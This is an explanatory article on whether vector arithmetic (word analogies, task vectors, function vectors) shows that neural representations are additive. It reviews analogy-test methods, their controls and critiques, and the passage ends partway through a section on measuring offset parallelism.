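# Vector arithmetic as evidence of linear compositional structure: word analogies, task vectors and function vectors

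## What vector arithmetic is and what it is taken to show

Vector arithmetic, in the study of neural networks, means adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that a network uses for words, tasks or its own weights, and then checking whether the result is meaningful. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*. Researchers have since found that similar arithmetic works inside running language models and on the weights of trained models. Many of them interpret these results as evidence that a network represents a complex thing by adding up separate representations of its parts. Whether the arithmetic supports this interpretation is harder to judge than the examples suggest, because "the arithmetic works" can mean several different things.

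### Basic terms

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. The vectors in neural networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, but they are added and subtracted the same way, entry by entry. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word or other item. The offset between two items is the difference between their vectors, so *woman* − *man* is the arrow from *man* to *woman*.

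Researchers mostly compare vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so that only direction affects the result. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

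Older word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector. A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead passes text through a stack of layers and has a vector at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector, called the hidden state, depends on the surrounding text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Pre-training sets them using a broad body of data, and fine-tuning adjusts them by continuing the training on a narrower one. They stay fixed while the model runs. Written as one long list, a model's weights also form a vector, often with billions of entries.

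### Words, activations and weights

Researchers therefore do arithmetic on three quite different objects.

Adding and subtracting word vectors can answer analogy questions. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, which introduced word2vec, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked which word relates to *small* as *biggest* relates to *big*. They computed *biggest* − *big* + *small* and searched the vocabulary for the closest vector, which in a well-trained model belongs to *smallest*.

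Adding an activation vector changes a model's computation while it runs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the open model GPT-J prompts that paired countries with their capitals, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They call the sum of those averages a function vector. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips, windmills and cheese, but it continued with Amsterdam when they added the country-capital vector to its hidden states.

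Adding a vector to a model's weights produces a new model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights to get what they called a task vector. They added the task vectors of two image-classification tasks to one pre-trained model, and the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models, each fine-tuned on one of the tasks.

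The literature uses the term "task vector" in two senses. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". They took a hidden state from such a prompt, placed it into a run without examples and found that the model still performed the task. They called this hidden state a task vector too. In a footnote, they credit Ilharco and colleagues with the term and write that "we overload the term".

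Later authors have not tidied this up. *Learning without training* (2025) records the spread of the word from weights to activations, and *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out both usages side by side. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) applies the name to the function vectors of Todd and colleagues too. Separate names prevent a good deal of confusion:

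| Name | What it is | What one does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Fine-tuned weights minus pre-trained weights | Add it to the weights, which changes the model for every later input |
| In-context task vector | A hidden state taken from a prompt with examples | Put it in place of the hidden state in another run |
| Function vector | A sum of average attention-head outputs | Add it to the hidden state in another run |

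Hendel and colleagues replace a hidden state with a task vector instead of adding the vector to it. Their main experiment therefore shows that a vector can encode a task, but not that tasks can be combined by adding their vectors.

### The parallelogram before neural word vectors

The geometric account of analogy comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people store some concepts as points in a space, and that "A is to B as C is to D" means that the vector from A to B equals the vector from C to D. The ideal answer for D is then the point C + B − A. The four points form a parallelogram, so this is called the parallelogram model.

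Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested vector arithmetic on analogies between animals. They used a three-dimensional space that the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how dissimilar 30 mammals were, pair by pair. The dimensions were roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew analogies from this space at random (rat is to pig as goat is to what?) and offered 35 students four answers at increasing distances from the point that vector arithmetic gives as the ideal answer. The closest animal received 70.9% of the first choices and the most distant fewer than 5%.

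A second experiment gave the theory weaker support. If only the ideal point matters, two different analogies with the same ideal point should draw the same pattern of answers. They broadly did, but the total deviation was larger than chance would explain (a chi-squared of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom), and it remained high without the two worst cases. The researchers called the theory correct to a first approximation, and these results support little more than that. In a third experiment, they used analogies to teach 25 people three invented animals. The learners' ratings of how far each invented animal was from the real ones correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space.

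Rumelhart and Abrahamson claimed little generality for their model. Their space had no obvious place for the word *animal* itself, and they expected hierarchical relations to need a richer kind of memory structure. The space came from human ratings, not from a network that learns from text, and the parallelogram described human choices.

Word embeddings revived the parallelogram model of analogy in 2013, using the same formula with vectors learned from billions of words. Psychologists also returned to it, with mixed results. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) collected over 5,000 comparisons between word pairs and found that people's judgments of relational similarity violate symmetry and the triangle inequality, two properties that any ordinary distance must have. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues,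 2026) is more favourable. It gave 846 analogy problems to six language models and had people rate a large sample of the answers alongside earlier human ones. Raters preferred the models' answers in five cases out of six, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the preferred answers fitted the parallelogram more closely. But the fit was measured in GloVe, a separate set of word embeddings, so it doesn't show how the six models arrived at their answers.

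### Additivity and the interaction term

The parallelogram is the smallest case of a more general property. Suppose that items vary along two factors, such as rank and sex, and write v(i,j) for the vector of the item with rank i and sex j. The vectors are additive if

v(i,j) = m + a_i + b_j

where m is a constant vector, a_i is the contribution of the rank and b_j the contribution of the sex. The important point is what the formula leaves out. The contribution b_j does not depend on i, so "female" adds the same thing to a commoner as to a monarch. Statisticians use the same model for two-way tables, and they call any departure from it an interaction.

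For four items, the interaction term is v11 − v12 − v21 + v22. If the vectors are additive, every m, a and b cancels and the term is zero. The reverse also holds. If the term is zero, then v22 = v21 + v12 − v11, which is the sum of a constant v11, a contribution v21 − v11 from the second rank and a contribution v12 − v11 from the second sex. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) works through this for *woman*, *man*, *queen* and *king* and concludes that the linear analogy holds exactly when the interaction term is zero. With more than two ranks or sexes, the term must be zero for every set of four items formed from two ranks and two sexes.

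Two dimensions are enough to see it:

| | Commoner | Royal |
|---|---|---|
| Male | man (1,0) | king (4,1) |
| Female | woman (1,2) | queen (4,3) |

Here the interaction term, *man* − *woman* − *king* + *queen*, is (1 − 1 − 4 + 4, 0 − 2 − 1 + 3), or (0,0). Royalty adds (3,1) and femaleness adds (0,2), so adding both to *man*, at (1,0), gives (4,3), which is *queen*. If *queen* were at (5,2) instead, the interaction term would be (1,−1), and no choice of parts would reproduce all four points.

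The choice of parts is partly arbitrary. If the constant were the average of the four words instead of *man*, the contributions would change but the word vectors would not. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves more generally that two sets of parts that yield the same embeddings differ only by a fixed shift for each factor. The offsets within a factor are therefore meaningful, but the vector for "royalty" on its own is not. Additivity also does not require the parts to be at right angles, and (3,1) and (0,2) in the table are not.

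Additivity is a strict constraint. Combining ten ranks with ten professions gives a hundred items, and an additive scheme determines all hundred vectors from just nineteen (one constant and nine contributions for each factor). *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) notes that, for embeddings in general, vectors placed without this constraint will almost never satisfy it. So if a trained network comes close to additivity across a large table, that needs an explanation.

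### Retrieval, geometry and causation

Reports of successful arithmetic usually establish one of three claims, and readers easily take it for all three.

*Retrieval* is the claim that the right item lies nearest to the computed point. This can be true even when the four words do not form a parallelogram. For example, with *queen* moved to (5,2), *king* − *man* + *woman* still gives (4,3). The cosine similarity of that point is 0.97 to *queen*, 0.92 to *king*, 0.89 to *woman* and 0.80 to *man*, so the test still returns *queen*. A real vocabulary makes the test harder because it has many more competitors, but researchers usually make it easier by excluding the three question words, as Mikolov and colleagues did.

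*Geometry* is the claim that the offsets are parallel. In the broken example, the arrow from *man* to *woman* is (0,2) and the arrow from *king* to *queen* is (1,1), so they are 45 degrees apart. Parallel offsets are not enough for additivity because, as Trager and colleagues stress, the differences must be equal and not merely share a direction. If *queen* is moved to (4,2), the two arrows point the same way, but the arrow from *king* to *queen* is half as long as the other and the interaction term is (0,−1). Cosine similarity between offsets does not detect this because it ignores length.

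*Causation* is the claim that adding the vector changes what the model does in the predicted way. Testing this requires an intervention, because stored vectors can form a neat pattern that the rest of the network never uses, and measuring the vectors alone cannot rule this out. Todd and colleagues wrote that they sought "causal features rather than just correlations", and the Amsterdam example is causal evidence of this kind. However, a causal result for one vector does not establish additivity. Even though the country-capital vector makes GPT-J name capitals, a separate experiment is needed to test whether the sum of two function vectors would make it perform two operations in combination.

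### From working sums to independent parts

Papers rarely spell out the inference from any of these results to the conclusion that networks compose independent parts. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026), for instance, starts from the "widely acknowledged" linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode abstract meaning as linear vectors, and the first work it cites for this is a 2013 paper on word embeddings. It thus uses a finding about word vectors to support an assumption about how transformers handle tasks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* makes a stronger claim in its title, that models need linear structure to handle new combinations.

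The inference has two steps. The first goes from successful arithmetic to additive vectors, and the moved *queen* shows how it can fail. The second goes from additive vectors to a network that works by combining parts, and it can fail even when the vectors form a perfect parallelogram. Suppose a lookup table stores (1,0), (1,2), (4,1) and (4,3) next to the four words. The entries are exactly additive, but the table has no component for royalty or sex, and it never adds anything. Once trained, word2vec is also a lookup table with one stored vector per word, so any additive pattern in it must come from the training procedure and the text.

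## Word-analogy tests and the controls run on them

Most of the evidence for additive patterns in word embeddings comes from analogy questions, which are tests of retrieval. These questions are usually written "a is to a* as b is to what?", where b* is the missing word. In "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", a is *man*, a* is *woman*, b is *king* and b* is *queen*.

The standard rule, known as 3CosAdd, answers with the word x that has the highest value of

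cos(x, a* − a + b)

among all words in the vocabulary except a, a* and b. Barring those three words is the exclusion rule. Mikolov and colleagues mention it in a single parenthesis of their word2vec paper, and it looks like a technicality. Later work found that most of the method's success disappears without it.

### The 2013 question sets

Two sets of questions from 2013 became standard. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, introduced the first, which has 8,000 questions about grammar, typically of the form "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?". The paper's best vectors, a composite from several recurrent neural networks trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, scored 39.6%. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses word counts, scored at most 16.5% on the same text, while guessing gets a small fraction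 of a percent.

The second set, usually called the Google set, came with word2vec. It has 8,869 semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 syntactic ones (plurals, tenses, comparatives) across 14 relations. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for each relation by hand, then joined the pairs two at a time, so a list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so synonyms counted as errors.

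On this set, other groups' published vectors scored between 1.8% and 12.3%, although most of those groups had used much less training text. Mikolov and colleagues' skip-gram model, which learns word vectors by predicting the words around a given word, scored 53.3% with 300-entry vectors and 783 million words of text. With 1,000 entries and six billion words, it scored 65.6%.

For the counterpart of Japan's *sushi*, the smaller skip-gram model returned *bratwurst* for Germany, *tapas* for France and *pizza* for the USA. For the chemical symbol of uranium, it returned *plutonium*. The wrong answers are on the right topic but don't fit the requested relation.

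Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. One would expect this if each offset were a shared direction plus noise specific to the two words. But averaging could also help by making unrelated offsets cancel, which leaves the computed point closer to b, and for some relations the word nearest to b is already the right answer.

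### 3CosAdd as three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that 3CosAdd can be rewritten without any reference to offsets. The experiments of 2013 scaled every word vector to length 1. For such vectors the cosine is simply the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, so

cos(x, a* − a + b) = (x·a* − x·a + x·b) / |a* − a + b|

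The denominator is the length of the computed point. It is the same for every candidate x and cannot affect which candidate wins. The rule therefore picks the word with the highest value of

cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

3CosAdd searches for a word similar to a* and to b but not to a. The two formulas always give the same answer, so the algebra does not refute the parallelogram, but it shows that every success can also be described in terms of word similarity alone. Under that description, one large similarity can outweigh the other two.

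Levy and Goldberg give an example in which this happens. They asked "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" using plain count vectors, in which each entry records how strongly a word is associated with one particular neighbouring word in one particular position. The strength is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance predicts, with negative values set to zero. The candidates *Iraq* and *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, had these similarities:

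| Similarity | *Iraq* | *Mosul* |
|---|---|---|
| To *Baghdad* (added) | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| To *England* (added) | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| To *London* (subtracted) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 3CosAdd score | 0.217 | 0.244 |

*Iraq* is only slightly more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, because both are countries. The similarity to *Baghdad* is several times larger, which makes *Mosul* the answer. Neural embeddings of the same text give the same wrong answer.

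Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides where 3CosAdd adds and subtracts:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Multiplication makes proportional differences count, so *Iraq*'s greater similarity to *England* (0.049 against 0.031) now gives it the higher score, 0.259 to 0.236.

Levy and Goldberg then compared count vectors with word2vec embeddings, both built from about 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They also tried a rule called PairDirection, which compares only the directions of the offsets. The answer is the word x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a).

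| Rule | Vectors | 2013 grammar set | Google set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | word2vec | 53.98% | 62.70% |
| 3CosAdd | Counts | 29.04% | 45.05% |
| 3CosMul | word2vec | 59.09% | 66.72% |
| 3CosMul | Counts | 56.83% | 68.24% |
| PairDirection | word2vec | 9.26% | 14.51% |
| PairDirection | Counts | 0.66% | 0.75% |

The count vectors do about as well on analogies as the neural ones when 3CosMul replaces 3CosAdd, even though they are a table of corpus statistics with hundreds of thousands of columns that no network learned. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already present in the counts rather than discovering new ones. Success on analogies is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to neural networks.

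3CosMul solves analogies better than the rule that adds vectors, yet it never computes a point in the space, and nothing in its formula corresponds to completing a parallelogram. Success on analogies therefore does not by itself show that word vectors are additive.

PairDirection should do well if offsets are parallel, but it fails badly. Levy and Goldberg attribute the failure to the size of the vocabulary. The rule ignores distance, so any word in roughly the right direction from b is a candidate, however far away. For *man*, *woman* and *king*, it tends to find female things unrelated to royalty. A third test removes the distant candidates by supplying a list of related word pairs to rank, and on it PairDirection beat 3CosAdd by 44.77% to 38.49%. Offset directions thus contain some information about relations, but they are not nearly consistent enough to single out one word among 189,533.

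Many of the remaining errors repeat the same wrong word. In 39% of all their errors, the embeddings gave a wrong word that they gave at least ten times for the same relation. For example, they wrongly returned *Fresno* 82 times among the questions about American cities. Since the offset changes from question to question, a word returned for dozens of different questions is evidently returned because of the neighbourhood it occupies.

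### Linzen's baselines

If nearness to b contributes so much, the obvious control is to leave the offset out and see how much of the score remains. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, did this on the Google set, using skip-gram embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia. He compared eight ways of choosing an answer:

| Name | Highest value of | Question words barred | What it isolates |
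|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | cos(x, a* − a + b) | No | The offset method taken literally |
| Add | cos(x, a* − a + b) | Yes | 3CosAdd as researchers use it |
| Only-b | cos(x, b) | Yes | The nearest neighbour of b |
| Ignore-a | cos(x, a* + b) | Yes | Similarity to a* and b, with no subtraction |
| Add-opposite | cos(x, −(a* − a) + b) | Yes | A step in the wrong direction |
| Multiply | cos(x, a*) · cos(x, b) / cos(x, a) | Yes | 3CosMul |
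| Reverse (add) | cos(x, a − a* + b*) | Yes | 3CosAdd on the question asked backwards |
| Reverse (only-b) | cos(x, b*) | Yes | The nearest neighbour of b* |

In the reversed questions the expected answer is b, and the barred words are a, a* and b*.

The vanilla method almost never worked. The word nearest to the computed point was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, leaving 2% for all other words in the vocabulary. In *king* − *man* + *woman*, b is *king*, so the method would usually return *king*.

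With the exclusion rule in place, accuracy ranged from .13 in the worst category to .90 in the best. It was high for capitals and comparatives and low for currencies and adverbs, so the split does not match the division between grammar and world knowledge. Multiply scored .03 higher than Add on average.

The most striking results were on plurals, where Only-b, which uses neither of the example words, scored .70. Add-opposite, which moves the singular's vector away from the plural direction, still scored .45. A noun's plural tends to be its nearest neighbour, so a high score on this category is weak evidence that a consistent plural direction exists.

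Linzen trained three sets of embeddings that differed only in how many words of context the model saw on either side of each word. The comparison shows how misleading the headline number can be:

| Context window | Add | Add's lead over Ignore-a | Add's lead over Only-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | .53 | .41 | .42 |
| 5 words | .60 | .29 | .36 |
| 10 words | .58 | .26 | .33 |

Of the three, the two-word embeddings have the lowest accuracy but the largest lead over the baselines. That lead makes them the best evidence for consistent offsets, so ranking the three by accuracy alone would be misleading.

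Linzen's other control was to ask each question backwards. If four vectors form an exact parallelogram, then b* = a* − a + b, which rearranges to b = a − a* + b*. The reversed question should be just as easy, because it uses the same offset with the sign changed. But accuracy fell in most categories, by .11 on average. It fell from .69 to .17 for American cities and from .90 to .53 for common capitals.

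The result for cities arises because a state has many cities, so the offsets from city to state are unlikely to all be equal, and "which city?" has no single right answer. Capitals and countries match one to one, so the drop there is harder to dismiss. Across categories, the change in Add's accuracy correlated at .72 with the change in Only-b's, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from differences in how crowded the neighbourhoods are at the two ends of the relation.

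### A right answer from opposite offsets

A small example shows how 3CosAdd can give the right plural when the plural offsets have nothing in common. Take five words with two-entry vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| *banana* | (2, 10) |
| *bananas* | (2, 9) |
| *car* | (10, 0) |
| *cars* | (10, 1) |
| *truck* | (10, 4) |

The offset from *banana* to *bananas* is (0, −1), and the offset from *car* to *cars* is (0, 1). These point in opposite directions, so the two pairs share no plural direction, and the interaction term is large relative to the offsets.

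For "*banana* is to *bananas* as *car* is to what?", 3CosAdd computes *bananas* − *banana* + *car*, which is (10, −1). This point has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to *car*, 0.980 to *cars*, 0.887 to *truck* and about 0.1 to the two fruit words. The exclusion rule removes *car*, so 3CosAdd returns *cars*, the closest remaining word, which counts as correct.

Only-b would also have succeeded, since *cars* is the nearest neighbour of *car*. So would Add-opposite, which here lands exactly on *cars*. The question is easy because the step is short, the right answer is close by and the exclusion rule has removed the only closer word. Judging by Linzen's figures of .70 and .45, many real plural questions resemble this one.

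### Accuracy and distance

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested whether the same dependence holds beyond the Google set, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, with 50 word pairs per relation. It includes many relations missing from the Google set, such as synonyms, parts of wholes and words formed with prefixes and suffixes. The best GloVe model scores under 30% on BATS, compared with 75% for GloVe on the Google set.

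Rogers and colleagues sorted the questions by how similar the words were to each other. Accuracy fell as b* moved away from b, and 3CosAdd did best when all three question words were close to one another and to the answer. In nearly 40% of correctly answered questions, b* was among the ten nearest neighbours of b. This partly explains why accuracy differed between types of relation. It was 0.59 for inflected forms such as *strong* and *stronger*, which occur in much the same contexts, but 0.08 for derived words such as *govern* and *government*, which do not. word2vec showed the same trends as GloVe, and 3CosMul depended on distance in the same way as 3CosAdd.

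A correlation with distance doesn't prove that offsets are inconsistent. If the main difference between *France* and *Paris* is that one is the capital of the other, then the two words ought to be similar in other respects, and a successful question would involve close words even under the parallelogram account. Rogers and colleagues have more direct evidence in a single verb. They asked for the counterpart of *marry* ten times, each time with a different example of the prefix *re-*:

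| Example pair | Answer for *marry* |
|---|---|
| *acquire*, *reacquire* | *fiancée* |
| *tell*, *retell* | *betrothed* |
| *engage*, *reengage* | *eloped* |
| *appear*, *reappear* | *marries* |
| *establish*, *reestablish* | *marries* |
| *invest*, *reinvest* | *marries* |
| *adjust*, *readjust* | *marrying* |
| *arrange*, *rearrange* | *marrying* |
| *discover*, *rediscover* | *marrying* |
| *apply*, *reapply* | *remarry* |

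The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same in all ten questions, so it cannot explain why nine fail and one succeeds. The offset must differ from one verb pair to another, even though the prefix *re-* is about as regular as any in English. Ten questions about one verb are a small sample, and Rogers and colleagues chose them as an illustration.

They also raise a logical objection to reading the sum as a combination of meanings. Addition works in any order, so (*remarry* − *marry*) + *write* and (*write* − *marry*) + *remarry* are the same vector. The first sounds like "write again", but the second makes no sense as an operation on meanings. This objection weakens the semantic interpretation of the arithmetic more than the geometric one, since either pair of opposite sides of a parallelogram can serve as "the relation".

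3CosAdd can fail on relations that are present in the embeddings in some form, but not as one offset that works for every pair. Another method, LRCos, can recover such relations. It trains a classifier to recognise the class of the missing word (female people, say) and then picks the member of that class most similar to b. When Rogers and colleagues compared the two methods on BATS, LRCos was far more accurate, and it did just as well with the question words allowed as without them. Like 3CosAdd, it did worse on distant words.

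### Scores without the exclusion rule

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, measured how much scores on the Google analogy test depend on excluding the question words as possible answers and on scaling all vectors to length 1, both common practices in the field. She tested GloVe vectors of three sizes with and without each practice.

| Vector entries | Standard test | Question words allowed | Vectors not scaled | Neither habit |
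|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24 | 30.43 | 20.58 | 17.96 |
| 100 | 63.19 | 33.47 | 49.92 | 34.44 |
| 300 | 71.85 | 19.42 | 65.32 | 25.94 |

Scores in the first column rise with vector size, a pattern that made analogy scores look like a measure of quality. The pattern no longer holds when the question words are allowed as answers. The score for the 300-entry vectors then drops from 71.85 to 19.42, the lowest of the three. When the answer was a question word, it was b 99% of the time, which agrees with Linzen's result on different embeddings.

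Schluter infers from this that a and a* often lie so close together that the offset between them is near zero. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, dispute this explanation because they find that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Schluter and Fournier et al. agree that adding the offset to b gives a vector that is still closer to b than to any other word.

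Scaling deserves more suspicion than it usually gets because it changes the geometry being tested. In the exact parallelogram used earlier, scaling to length 1 moves *man* to (1,0), *king* to (0.97,0.24), *woman* to (0.45,0.89) and *queen* to (0.8,0.6). The interaction term goes from zero to roughly (0.38,−0.54), so scaling can make an additive set of vectors non-additive before the test begins. Schluter argues that scaling inflates the scores, and in the standard test it does. But when the question words are allowed as answers, the 300-entry vectors score higher unscaled, so scaling can raise or lower the scores.

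She also gives a theoretical reason not to expect analogies at all. Embedding methods assume that words used in similar contexts should have similar vectors. Suppose a method has grouped nationalities (*Frenchman*, *Spaniard*, *Dane*) in one place and languages (*French*, *Spanish*, *Danish*) in another. Shuffling the vectors within the first group would not change the average similarity among its members, but it would destroy every analogy between the groups.

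The argument proves that grouping alone does not guarantee analogies. Schluter's conclusion that training leaves analogies to chance does not follow, because a shuffle that gives *Dane* the vector of *Frenchman* also changes how similar *Dane* is to *Danish* and *Denmark*, and text contains plenty of evidence about which of these words go together.

Finally, she criticizes the diagram that often accompanies analogy results, in which parallel lines connect countries to their capitals. Such diagrams come from principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the direction from one cluster to the other is likely to dominate the projection, and the lines will look roughly parallel even if the offsets differ from pair to pair. The diagram is therefore not evidence that the vectors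 form parallelograms in the original 300 dimensions.

### Analogies that the rule produced

The exclusion rule had consequences outside the study of embeddings. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, used analogies to show that word2vec vectors trained on Google News contain gender stereotypes. Besides the analogy in its title, the paper reported that the same system completes "*father* is to *doctor* as *mother* is to" with *nurse*. Examples like these spread widely as proof of bias in language models.

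Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the software could not have given the unbiased answer to "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?" That answer is *doctor*, but the exclusion rule removes every word in the question before the search starts, so the program has to return a different word.

They altered the standard code to allow the question words and reran the well-known examples on the Google News vectors:

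| Question | 3CosAdd with the exclusion rule | 3CosAdd without it |
|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

3CosMul gave the same answers in all six cases. Without the rule, accuracy on the full Google set fell from .71 to .21 for 3CosAdd and from .73 to .45 for 3CosMul.

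The right-hand column does not show that the embeddings are unbiased. Linzen's figures show that without the rule, the test almost always returns a question word, whatever the question is about, so *doctor* would probably appear there even if the vectors were full of stereotypes. The test is uninformative either way, because the rule forbids the neutral answer and removing the rule yields little else. Nissim and colleagues criticize the test, but they hold that embeddings do contain human biases, based on other kinds of evidence.

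Bolukbasi and colleagues also devised a formula that takes only a pair such as *he* and *she* and searches for other pairs whose offset has a similar direction and whose words lie within a set distance of each other. Nissim and colleagues found it less open to leading questions but sensitive to its settings. For *man*, *doctor* and *woman*, it returned *midwife* under the original settings, *nurse* with a smaller vocabulary, *gynecologist* with a larger one and *doctors* with a tighter distance limit. The original vocabulary included only the 50,000 most frequent words, so it excluded *gynecologist*, which is number 51,839.

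Selective reporting made matters worse. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*". Nissim and colleagues discovered, and Manzini's team confirmed, that the code had reversed the query, so the actual result was "*caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*". Manzini's team had searched the list of returned words for one that fitted, and found one despite the error.

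The corrected version had new examples, which Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce using 3CosAdd without the exclusion rule. In five out of six, one of the words in the query ranked above the paper's answer. A third version replaced the examples again, and one of its reported answers, *warzone*, had an average rank of 7,172. A ranked list of the whole vocabulary will contain a striking analogy somewhere, and a reader who sees only the chosen word cannot tell how far down the list it was.

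The exclusion rule can also lower a model's score. Rogers and colleagues give the question "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" The right answer is *white*, which the rule forbids. The same problem arises with verbs such as *split*, whose past tense looks the same as the present, and with Singapore, which shares its name with its capital.

### Replies in defence of the test

Linzen concedes in a footnote that a person who understands the task would also leave out the three question words. A person asked "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" would not consider replying "*king*". This is a fair defence of using the rule in a program meant to solve analogies well.

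Excluding the three input words from the possible answers is harder to justify when the test is used as evidence for the geometric claim. People rule out *king* because they understand what an analogy is, but in the program a line of code rules it out, so the resulting accuracy depends on both the vectors and the code. Linzen himself notes that the rule improves the solver but makes its success weaker evidence about how the space is organised. The rule excludes only three words out of nearly 200,000, but one of them is the nearest word to the computed point about nine times out of ten.

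Linzen's own results provide a better defence, because Add and Multiply beat every baseline in every category. With the five-word window, Add's overall accuracy was .60, against .24 for the nearest neighbour of b (Only-b) and .31 for the word closest to a* and b together (both baseline figures are calculated from the leads he reports). Even for plurals, where Only-b does best, Rogers and colleagues put the gain from the offset at about ten percentage points. If offsets were pure noise, adding one to b should give worse answers than using b alone. The controls therefore weaken the evidence for consistent offsets considerably, but a good part of it remains.

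Critics have sometimes treated the faults of the word-analogy test as proof that the regularities do not exist. Fournier and colleagues object that this confuses the test with the regularities it is meant to measure, which may exist even if the test is flawed.

### What a retrieval score can show

As in the example of the moved *queen*, a word can be the right answer without completing the parallelogram. In real embeddings, it can be very far from the computed point. In the only question about *marry* that was answered correctly, the cosine similarity between *remarry* and the computed point was 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. An exact parallelogram would give an angle of zero. Scaling the vectors to length 1 may account for some of the difference, but a test that counts an answer this far away as correct cannot distinguish an additive space from one with large interaction terms.

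Accuracy also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. The same four vectors can pass in a sparse region of the space and fail in a crowded one, even if their offsets are the same. An analogy score therefore reflects both the consistency of the offsets and the layout of the surrounding words, which confounds comparisons between two models or between two relations in one model. Linzen recommended reporting Only-b, and possibly Ignore-a, alongside the analogy score, which is hard to interpret without them.

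A clear lead over those baselines means that the offset taken from one pair contains information about where the partner of another word lies. That information may be fairly coarse. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, any offset from the first region to the second will help with every question about capitals, even an offset from *France* to *Beijing*. The lead over Only-b therefore does not show whether the offset links each country to its own capital or only points from the region of countries to the region of capitals.

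Low scores need the same caution, since LRCos recovers relations that 3CosAdd misses. High and low scores are both hard to interpret because the test reduces the positions of four vectors to a single right or wrong answer, discarding the lengths and angles that would show how close the vectors come to forming a parallelogram.

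## Direct measurement of whether word offsets are parallel

Fournier and colleagues (2020) measured the angles between offsets instead of marking analogy answers right or wrong. They first found that parallel offsets contribute less to an analogy score than the similarity of the two words within a pair. They then designed a measure that compares the offsets of correctly matched pairs with those of shuffled pairs.

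### The parts of an analogy score

Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. In "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*", o_a is the arrow from *man* to *woman* and o_b the arrow from *king* to *queen*. The analogy score of the right answer is the cosine similarity between the computed point, b + o_a, and b*. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, this is

(b + o_a)·b* = b·b* + o_a·b*

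Since b* equals b + o_b, the last part splits again:

(b + o_a)·b* = b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b

The term b·b* is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close *king* is to *queen*. The offset similarity, o_a·o_b, is the only term that reflects whether the two offsets are parallel. The remaining term, o_a·b, compares the example offset with the start word. It doesn't involve b*, so it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking.

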